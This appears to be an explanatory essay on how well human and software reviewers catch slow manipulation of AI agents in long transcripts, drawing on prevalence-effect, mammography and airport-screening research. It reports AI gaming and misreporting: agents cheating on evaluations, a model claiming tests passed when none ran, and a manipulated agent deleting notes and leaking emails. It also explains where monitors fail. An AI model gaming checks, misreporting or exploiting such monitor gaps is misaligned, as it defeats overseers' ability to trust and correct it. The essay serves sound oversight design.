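In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked untrained people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Wolfe recounts that people missed a larger share of the tools when tools appeared in 2% of pictures than in 50%, and also raised fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person decided, so nobody missed a tool by looking away at the wrong moment, as they could miss a skipped step on Mackworth's clock.

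Trained professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half contained cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

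The two settings differed in stakes as well as in the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory readings affected no patients. That would normally be a reason to take less care, so it probably doesn't explain why they missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. Wolfe reports similar results for specialists who read cervical cancer tests and for newly trained airport screeners. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an exception, in which rarity did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

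#### Sensitivity or criterion

The prevalence effect is mainly a change in criterion, meaning how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was much stricter (a standardised difference of 1.80). The difference in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The shift in criterion was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices.

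The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. The radiologists may also have lost some sensitivity in normal work. Their hit and false-alarm rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 there and 1.8 in the laboratory, though with only 100 mammograms the difference could be due to chance.

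People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, so Wolfe calls the change in criterion important but "not the whole story". Stopping early could be worse with a transcript than with a picture, because the decisive message may be 40,000 words in. Some misses may also be hasty answers, since people in one experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response.

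The effect seems to extend beyond pictures. In a simulated office job, people dealt with 300 emails, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. Emails are more like transcripts than luggage is, though an email is much shorter than a transcript.

If the reviewers in the example responded to rarity by flagging fewer sessions, and their hit rate fell from 60% to 30%, they would raise only 77 false alarms a week instead of 500. Each flag would be more likely to be correct, and their managers might well see this as an improvement. But seven manipulated sessions would get through each week instead of four.

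A reviewer is probably more at risk of flagging too little than too much, because looking for one bad turn in a long transcript is more like a search than like the mock ethics board's task. The students on that board, who received no feedback, shifted toward flagging too much. In search tasks, according to Caruso and colleagues, leaving out feedback usually shrinks the prevalence effect without reversing it.

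#### Rarer than most experiments

Only 0.1% of the sessions in the example are manipulated, whereas most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed used rates of 2% to 5%. A smartphone game in which players search luggage provides data closer to the example's rate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items whose type appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose type appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, drew on millions of searches, so the gap isn't due to a small sample.

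The 27% can't simply replace the 60% in the example, because it describes rare kinds of item. Players may have missed these partly because they hardly knew what they looked like. Reviewers could likewise miss kinds of manipulation they have rarely seen. A reviewer who has seen many users complain until they get a concession may recognise the next one, but still miss the first user who hides new instructions in a shared document.

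Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection: inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also increased false alarms. Newly trained airport screeners improved during such a burst, and Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they stayed better when threats became rare again. Such bursts suit a company that would accept more false alarms to catch more manipulation, but they won't make reviewers better at telling manipulation from harmless conversation.

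### Timely review or complete review

After-the-fact review may come too late, and live approval shows reviewers only one step. Thorough live approval would also take more people than reading the transcripts does. If each session in the example had 200 actions, reviewers would face two million requests a week. At ten seconds each, which isn't long enough to read what led up to a request, that would take about 140 people. At two minutes each, it would take almost 1,700.

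If errors were independent, a reviewer who wrongly stopped 1% of harmless actions would interrupt about 87% of harmless sessions at least once. Users would soon complain, which would give the reviewer a strong reason to approve more actions.

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving every step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every action.

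This shows that users who stop approving actions may still be paying attention, but it doesn't show they would catch manipulation. They most often interrupted to give Claude technical information or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. Suspicion that someone else was steering the agent was not among the five most common reasons.

A company can make review both timely and complete by holding each irreversible action until someone has read the whole transcript. If the transcript is 50,000 words long, this would delay an email to a customer by at least three and a half hours, and longer if the email came up for review overnight. That delay may be acceptable for a large payment, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that answers customers' questions. Holding irreversible actions also doesn't prevent harm that builds up through reversible steps, as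 when an agent gradually stops helping the people it works for.

### What a late catch can still achieve

Catching manipulation late can prevent further attempts if reviewers cover the sessions that matter, but reviewing a small random sample hardly helps. Suppose someone keeps manipulating the agent until a reviewer catches them and the company blocks them. If reviewers read every transcript and catch 60% of the manipulated ones, the person manipulates 1.7 sessions on average, including the one in which they are caught. The average rises to 2.1 if reviewers read only the 500 sessions with irreversible actions, and to 167 if they read a random 1%.

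Occasional checks may come too late. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for 15 years, and the National Research Council estimates that three polygraph tests in that time would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

Catching one manipulated session also makes others easier to find, because reviewers know where to look, as AISI's staff did after their first alert. If half of a known manipulator's other sessions were also manipulated, 92% of those the reviewers in the example flagged would be manipulated. Reviewers could also search other users' sessions for the same wording or shared document.

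The company can then correct the agent. Ash's owner could have removed the link to the constitution from its memory, restored the deleted notes if he had a copy, and stopped guests from giving it orders. The false rules would have kept affecting every later conversation until someone fixed this, so finding them after a week would have been much better than after a year. A reviewer who found the email theft a week late could at least have warned the people whose messages Ash had disclosed.

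## Whether software that reads first makes human review work

A company that can't pay 870 people to read transcripts could have software read them all and have people judge only the ones it selects. Supporters of this approach accept much of the criticism of human review, including that people tire, miss rare cases and can't keep up with the volume. They think a person can still judge a suspicious passage well once software has found it.

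A language model separate from the agent reads each transcript and scores how likely it is that someone manipulated the agent. Transcripts that score above a cut-off go to a person, along with the passages that led to the score. That person decides whether anything went wrong and what to do about it.

### What can go wrong at each step

The score is useful only if the software recognises manipulation. Automated monitors also miss subtle misbehaviour. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests in which two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

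*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from several organisations that test AI models, including AISI. Dubois and colleagues suggest cutting long transcripts into pieces, or reading only a part, such as the last ten messages, because models often struggle with long transcripts. This works for finding a single error or refusal, but with slow manipulation every piece may look acceptable, because the software has the same narrow view as a person approving one action at a time. Dubois and colleagues note that some signals, such as inconsistency across a conversation, need the full context.

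When software selects transcripts for human review, someone has to choose the cut-off score. Like a reviewer's own criterion, the cut-off trades misses against false alarms, but nobody reads a transcript that scores below it.

The evidence can also be misleading. Models sometimes include content that isn't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues advise making them cite the relevant lines. Even accurate citations may be incomplete. A reviewer who saw only the message in which Ash agreed to leave its server would know something was wrong, but not that Ash had already deleted the researchers' details. The reviewer can then decide wrongly, for instance by accepting the manipulator's reasons or trusting the software's score.

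When all four steps work, people have far less to read. Suppose the software flags 9 of the 10 manipulated sessions in the earlier example and 5% of the harmless ones. People then have about 509 transcripts to read each week, which takes 44 full-time readers instead of 870. With the same hit rate (60%) and false-alarm rate (5%) as before, they catch 5.4 manipulated sessions and raise 25 false alarms, compared with 6 and 500 when they read everything.

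Manipulation would also be more common in the reviewers' queue, at about 1 transcript in 57 instead of 1 in 1,000, which should weaken the prevalence effect. The estimate of 25 false alarms is optimistic, though, because a harmless transcript that software flags will often look suspicious to a person too.

### How much a second reader adds

Human review adds protection only if people catch some of the manipulated transcripts that the software misses. Suppose the software misses 10% of manipulated transcripts and people miss 40%. If the two sets of misses are independent, people also miss 40% of the transcripts that the software missed, so 4% get through (10% × 40%). If people miss every transcript that the software misses, 10% get through, the same as with software alone.

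The 4% figure also depends on people reading the transcripts that the software didn't flag. If they read only the flagged ones, they can't catch any manipulation the software missed, and they may dismiss some that it found.

| Who can stop the manipulation | How the misses relate | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | | 10% |
| Software or a person, both reading everything | Independent | 4% |
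| Software or a person, both reading everything | People miss all that the software misses | 10% |
| A person who reads only what the software flags | Independent | 46% |

In the last row, 10% of manipulated transcripts never reach a person, and the person dismisses 40% of the rest. Someone looking at a marked passage should do better than that. But even if they dismissed only a tenth of the manipulated transcripts they saw, 19% would get through, compared with 10% if the software acted alone. The person does reduce false alarms, and that may be well worth it if the alternative is software that blocks 500 harmless customers a week.

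In Anthropic's test of live approval, the automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and people blocked few of the ones it missed.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that software can improve human review comes from breast screening, where the work resembles reading transcripts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

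*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other, software first scored the mammograms from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas.

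Radiologists working with the software found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the software also cut the amount of reading by 44.2%. So the trial shows that people can miss fewer rare targets while doing less work and raising no more false alarms.

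#### What carries over to transcripts

A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the software decided only how much human attention each one got. A company that copied this design would need at least one person to read each transcript, which would take 870 readers in the example. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for having people read only what software selects.

The researchers could also find out later which cancers the radiologists had missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Per 1,000 women, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers and was followed by 1.55 interval cancers, a hit rate of 80.5%. Standard screening found 5.0 and was followed by 1.76.

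Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the hit rate would still have risen to 78%. The fall in interval cancers was too small to distinguish from chance, and some of the additional cancers might not have been found within two years without screening. Even so, a company reviewing agents would find such data useful, because missed manipulation is not always discovered later. Some manipulation leads to a theft that somebody notices, but the people whose emails Ash disclosed might never have found out.

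Someone manipulating an agent can also adapt to get past the software, which a tumour doesn't do. They can try different wording, see which attempts get an account blocked, and use what works.

Radiologists and software also tend to miss the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found, using past mammograms, that a newer version of the software used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If radiologists and software missed cancers independently, these percentages would be about equal. Part of the gap is probably due to interval cancers that were not visible at screening, which no reader could have caught. Similarly, a reviewer may be unable to catch slow manipulation from a transcript that looks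 ordinary because the harm happened in another session.

### Searching agents' transcripts for cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, has used this approach to check whether agents had cheated on its tests. It had run too many tests for people to read every transcript. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the system CAISI built in 2025.

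Three models each read a transcript, with a list of known ways to cheat on that test and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. For each suspected instance, they gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI's published results include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently succeeded.

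CAISI found a few such cases among many harmless transcripts. GPT-5 solved hacking puzzles three times by finding the answers online, and another OpenAI model, o3, did so once. A third, o4-mini, passed 5 of 498 programming tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the fault. On another test, an agent was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but flooded it with random data instead. Spot checks could easily have missed behaviour this rare.

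Two lessons in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* apply directly to manipulation. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewer models, because people could discard false alarms but might never learn of cases the models hadn't flagged. The models also became much more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution to each task, because they could then compare it with what the agent did. For a manipulated agent, the equivalent would be the baseline and a list of who may give the agent orders. Both would have to come from outside the conversation, where the manipulator can't edit them.

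Cheating is probably easier to find than slow manipulation. Downloading an answer is one visible act that breaks a known rule, and a model can point to the message where it happened. CAISI says its system may have missed some cheating, and it doesn't report what share the system caught.

### Finding the choice a user should check

A harder task is to find a decision that looks reasonable but that the user would want to know about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a test of this called AgentMonBench. One part uses 100 real sessions in which a developer eventually objected to a coding agent's decision, such as deleting saved data the developer wanted to keep. The monitor, a language model, sees only what happened before the objection. It has to identify the decision that most needs the user's confirmation and cite one or two pieces of evidence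 from the transcript.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on raw transcripts, and the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The researchers then used a program to group every request in a transcript with the actions and replies that followed from it, which raised the range to 37% to 61%.

Every session in that test contained a decision worth raising, and the monitors knew it. In a separate test, three models had to say whether a session contained such a decision at all. Half of the 100 sessions did. With reorganised transcripts, the results were:

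| Model | Flagged when there was something to raise | Flagged when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had a high hit rate because it flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 was the best of the three at telling the sessions apart, but its sensitivity was about 1.1, well below the 1.9 assumed for human reviewers in the example. Software with GLM-5.3's rates would flag 5 of the 10 manipulated sessions each week, along with about 1,600 harmless ones. These numbers are only a rough guide, because manipulation may be easier or harder to find than the decisions in this test.

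Longer sessions made the task harder. On raw transcripts, three of the models found correct evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in 42% of the longest third. Reorganising the transcripts raised the average for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

Better access to the evidence wouldn't have prevented most failures. Sun and colleagues examined the cases in which three models failed to identify the decision fully, even with reorganised transcripts. In these real sessions, the model had been given the relevant events every time. A monitor can therefore read the turn where an agent went wrong and fail to flag it, much as a person can.

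When a monitor finds the right decision, its evidence can give a user something specific to check. Sun and colleagues added their system to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and ran five research tasks with and without it. In one task, Codex could improve a model's score by adding 80 training examples, 8 of which came from the model's test data. Without the system, Codex reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points and didn't mention the overlap. With it, Codex traced the examples, told the user where they came from, and kept the original version. A user could confirm the overlap by looking at the 8 examples. But the researchers ran each task only once each way, and they didn't measure whether people make better decisions with such evidence.

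### Summaries that follow the plan

To save time, a company might give reviewers a summary instead of the transcript. A summary has to omit most of the conversation, and it is likely to omit the steps of slow manipulation because each one is unremarkable on its own.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much coding agents leave out when they summarise their own work. In 5,115 real sessions, the agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so some omission is inevitable.

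When an agent had followed its plan, the order of events in its report tended to match what it had done. The further it had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. The reports would therefore help a reviewer least in the sessions where the agent had drifted furthest.

These agents were describing their own work. A separate model would have no plan of its own to fall back on, and nobody seems to have tested whether it smooths over gradual changes in the same way. But any summary leaves out detail, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded from their studies of web-browsing agents that an account of the overall process can conceal errors in carrying it out.

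### When the software accepts the agent's story

The software reads the same messages that persuaded the agent, and they may persuade it too. If a model treats a privacy complaint as a good reason to delete files, it probably won't flag Ash's deletions.

A monitor has one advantage over the agent in that it hasn't made any concessions that the manipulator can remind it of. But it may still treat the agent's earlier concession as a reason for the next one, since that is how it appears in the transcript.

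Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found signs that a model can accept an agent's claims too readily. They used a model to judge whether the log of an agent's actions supported the claims in its report, then checked 99 of the verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, but a person reading the same logs accepted only 36%. In one unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Agreement between the model and the person was so poor that the researchers declined to draw conclusions from the model's verdicts.

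This evidence comes from only one model on one task, and nobody had manipulated the agents. It still suggests that the human reviewer should see the actions themselves, since the software may wrongly accept the agent's account of them. Dubois and colleagues add that models sometimes favour output from similar models. If a company uses the same model as both agent and monitor, the two could be more likely to miss the same problems.

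### Trusting the software's silence

Automation bias could lead people to read a transcript less carefully once software has passed it, as the British breast-screening readers may have done with mammograms.

The Swedish trial is somewhat reassuring about this. If radiologists had relaxed too much when the software gave a low score, interval cancers should have increased. Instead there were 12% fewer, although the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

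One way to avoid the problem is to hide the software's result until people have made their own judgment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This preserves the independence that makes a second reader useful, but people have to read everything, because if they saw only what the software selected, they would already know its result.

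Reviewers don't have to see the software's reasoning, however. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of presenting evidence to people judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's judgements for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

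When Jain and colleagues then showed the human raters the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, the raters relied on the AI too much. Showing them only search results and quotations worked better and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

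This is good evidence that people and software can do better together than either does alone. The benefit depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If a manipulator has given a plausible reason for every step, the software may report with high confidence that nothing happened, and the transcript will never reach a person. As raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made the raters less accurate.

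### Leaving routine decisions to software

Some people would go further and take humans out of routine decisions altogether. They think having a person confirm what software has already judged wastes attention that the person could give to a few important decisions. Evidence from breast screening offers some support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

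Anthropic applies this view in Claude Code's auto mode, which returns decisions to the user only if the software blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Two of Anthropic's results favour the change. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the software, whose miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

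We can't conclude much about slow manipulation from either result. Auto mode checks whether an action matches what the user wants. This is a sensible test when an outsider has hidden instructions in a web page, but when the user is the manipulator, each action does match what the user wants. The comparison of flagged sessions has the same gap because it leaves out harm that the user explicitly asked for, which includes harm that a user talks the agent into.

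Fixed rules are harder to evade through persuasion. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. An organisation can also add its own rules. A rule against showing the owner's emails to anyone else would have stopped Ash from disclosing them, however reasonable the request sounded, if somebody had thought to write it beforehand.

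## How to build and test a review that works

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) set out to derive the conditions that make someone an effective overseer of an AI system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change what the system does, know enough about it, be in a fit state to act on their own judgement, and want to do the job properly.

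These conditions describe the overseer, but an organisation also needs evidence that the review works. For slow manipulation, it could look for five things:

| A working review has | How to check |
|---|---|
| A measured hit rate on slow manipulation | Give reviewers test cases in which each step looks acceptable alone, and record their false-alarm rate too |
| Enough time and context | Compare the hours available with the length of the transcripts, and see whether reviewers can open the agent's files and earlier sessions |
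| Independence from the agent's account | See whether reviewers look at the agent's actions before its explanation of them |
| Power to stop the agent | Time how long the agent keeps running after a reviewer objects |
| Action on what reviewers find | Count how many confirmed cases led to a repair or a new limit |

A low hit rate can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task and points out that people can miss a cue because the interface hides it, they see it too briefly, or they lack attention, motivation or training. More training won't help a reviewer who has ten minutes to read 50,000 words.

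The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so we can't conclude that spending longer would have helped them catch the defects they missed. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the defect (4.14 against 3.49 out of 5), although their confidence was high either way. A manager could therefore learn more by asking reviewers how thoroughly they read a transcript than by asking how sure they are. A reviewer's rating is useful only when compared with their own usual rating, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others.

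### Two definitions of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person would unaided. The doctors in their experiment failed the first criterion when the AI was working well, because they were less accurate with its help than it was alone. Once the AI's performance deteriorated, they did better than the AI alone but worse than unaided doctors, so they met the first criterion but failed the second.

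The first criterion is too easy to meet if we compare the reviewer with the manipulated agent. The agent has already given in, so even a reviewer who stops one attempt a year does better. It is fairer to compare the reviewer with software that can block actions by itself, and to include false alarms in the comparison.

In the earlier example, software flagged 9 of the 10 manipulated sessions each week and about 500 harmless ones. If it blocked every flagged session without human review, it would miss one manipulated session and stop all 500 harmless ones. If people checked the flags first, 4.6 manipulated sessions would get through, but only 25 harmless ones would be stopped. With the earlier invented costs of €20,000 for a miss and €200 for a false alarm, errors would cost about €120,000 a week with software alone and €97,000 with people checking. Human review would therefore save about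 €23,000 a week, but the 44 readers would cost about €51,000 a week if each were paid €60,000 a year. Review would be worth its cost if each false alarm cost more than about €260, which is plausible if the software is blocking paying customers.

The second criterion is that reviewers who use summaries, scores or the agent's explanations should catch at least as much manipulation as they would by reading the transcript alone, without raising more false alarms. The British breast-screening readers would have failed this criterion on the cancers that their AI missed. To check whether reviewers meet it, an organisation would have to keep giving them some transcripts without these aids.

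### A baseline beside the transcript

One easy measure is to show reviewers the agent's original instructions and limits next to the transcript, with a list of who may change them. Nobody seems to have tested this on transcripts of manipulated agents, but radiologists do something similar when they compare a new mammogram with an older one.

The review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* reports that in five of six studies, radiologists recalled fewer women for further tests when they had earlier mammograms. The average recall rate was 26.6% with them and 37.9% without. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more of the cancers. If the same is true of transcripts, a baseline would mainly stop reviewers from flagging changes that the owner had authorised. That would still save a lot of work when most flags are wrong. A baseline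 might also help more than an old mammogram does, because it records what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it was like before.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three displays and found that people caught the most errors with the one that set out the task's requirements, but the interface they developed from it hardly improved accuracy. They also noticed that people's ideas about what counted as a correct result shifted while the agent worked. That is a good reason to write the baseline before the session starts and keep it where neither the agent nor its users can edit it.

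Reviewers could also read the beginning and end of a transcript before the middle. *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* describes a 2016 study by Hayward and colleagues that gives some support for comparing over a longer period. Radiologists who compared a mammogram with two or more earlier ones, rather than one, recalled 10% fewer women and found 2.3 more cancers per 1,000 examinations. This may be because slow growth is easier to see against an older image.

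Reading the first and last 2,000 words of a 50,000-word transcript takes about 17 minutes, compared with three and a half hours for the whole transcript. The shorter read would probably have been enough in Ash's case, but it would miss an agent that gave away emails halfway through and then returned to ordinary work.

### A second reader who hasn't seen the explanation

Breast screening also provides evidence on whether a second reader should know the first reader's decision. In England, two people read each mammogram, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they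 couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

Hiding the first reader's decision from the second had no clear effect on how many cancers the readers found. The comparison is imperfect, because the first readers also recalled fewer women when their decision was hidden, and nobody could have influenced them. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when the second reader worked independently and 76% when they didn't. Nobody in that programme adjudicated disagreements, and independent reading led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

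An independent second reader takes time and adds false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers among 99,013 mammograms. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. A company might accept the extra time and false alarms for transcripts that involve payments or access to private data, but probably not for every transcript.

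With a manipulated agent, it is more important to hide the agent's own explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They showed 125 high-school graduates an AI's answers to difficult maths and science questions, half of which were wrong. These are the results for three of the five groups, with the last column calculated from the accuracy that Palod and colleagues report:

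| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept any answer, while arguments on both sides seemed to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so even the 11-point difference in the last column could be due to chance.

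Some explanations may be safer than others. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people checking facts did not rely more on wrong advice when the AI extracted relevant evidence and explained how it supported the verdict, but it also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. A manipulated agent might cite only the evidence the manipulator gave it.

A second reviewer could judge the agent's actions before reading its explanation, and then read the explanation only alongside the arguments against it. However, doctors who made their own judgment first still deferred to an AI that was making mistakes.

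### Fewer decisions and fixed limits

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how companies already vary how much human review an agent's actions get. OpenAI's Operator asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires users to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who may change its details or add context before it runs.

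Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions might help them catch slow manipulation if each request showed the combined effect of several steps. Ash's owner might have approved one small edit to a memory file, but he would have had more reason to object to a request to delete everything about a group of researchers because a guest had complained. But a larger request could hide one harmful action among twenty harmless ones.

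The evidence for this is thin. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than single actions, but often because they want something different. In Yan's experiment, the group that received fewer requests blocked less of the agent's overreach. Wu and colleagues list two relevant but untested hypotheses: people read requests less closely as a session goes on, and previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions. They also suggest giving agents checkpoints so that people can undo mistakes. A checkpoint wouldn't help anyone notice manipulation, but it would have let Ash's owner restore the deleted notes.

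Fixed limits are a better defence than human review against the harms they cover, because they work even if no one notices the manipulation. They have to be outside the model, in software or account permissions that the conversation can't change.

Such limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. They also protect only against people who can't change them. Anthropic notes that a user can get around auto mode's fixed limits by switching to another mode or running the command themselves. A guest like Alex would have neither option. Nobody can write a limit for a harm they haven't thought of, such as an agent that gradually stops helping people.

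### What airports learned from seeded cases

Reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so an organisation that wants to measure their hit rate has to create cases with known answers. Seeded cases are test cases slipped into a reviewer's normal work. Airports have used them for years through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns that it was a test after spotting or missing the threat.

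EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and earlier studies found about 80% to 90%.

Those hit rates may not apply to real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the ratings suggest that 34% of the airport's test images looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a bag. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, their scores will overstate how well they find weapons.

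Manipulative messages pasted into an ordinary transcript could look odd, because the agent's later replies wouldn't reflect them. A better method would be to let testers manipulate a copy of the agent in a closed environment and use the whole transcript. To test live approval, an organisation could change only the text of a request, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

#### When the tests flatter the people tested

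The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had trouble using its test results. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no image-projection results in 2013. Software problems had kept the system off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines. The TSA also didn't analyse the results nationally.

The TSA also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. In 2015 a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran them. The earlier scores were probably too high because screeners could tell when a test was under way. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The TSA said the difference later shrank.

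GAO also found that the TSA didn't require airports to carry out the improvements it recommended after covert tests, or track whether they did. The TSA has since changed some practices. According to GAO, it issued new procedures for collecting image-projection results in October 2016, but covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general still found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017.

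A company reviewing agents could make the same mistakes. Reviewers may recognise seeded cases that their own team wrote, so someone outside the team should write them. Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on the seeded cases that reviewers miss.

#### Whether seeding improves detection

Seeded cases may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding seeded trials raised the share of rare letters they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making the letters appear more common, not from the feedback.

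In another experiment, 67 students looked for two letters, but the seeded trials contained only one of them. The students found more of that letter but no more of the other. If the same holds for transcripts, seeding only cases like Alex's complaints might not help reviewers notice an edited constitution.

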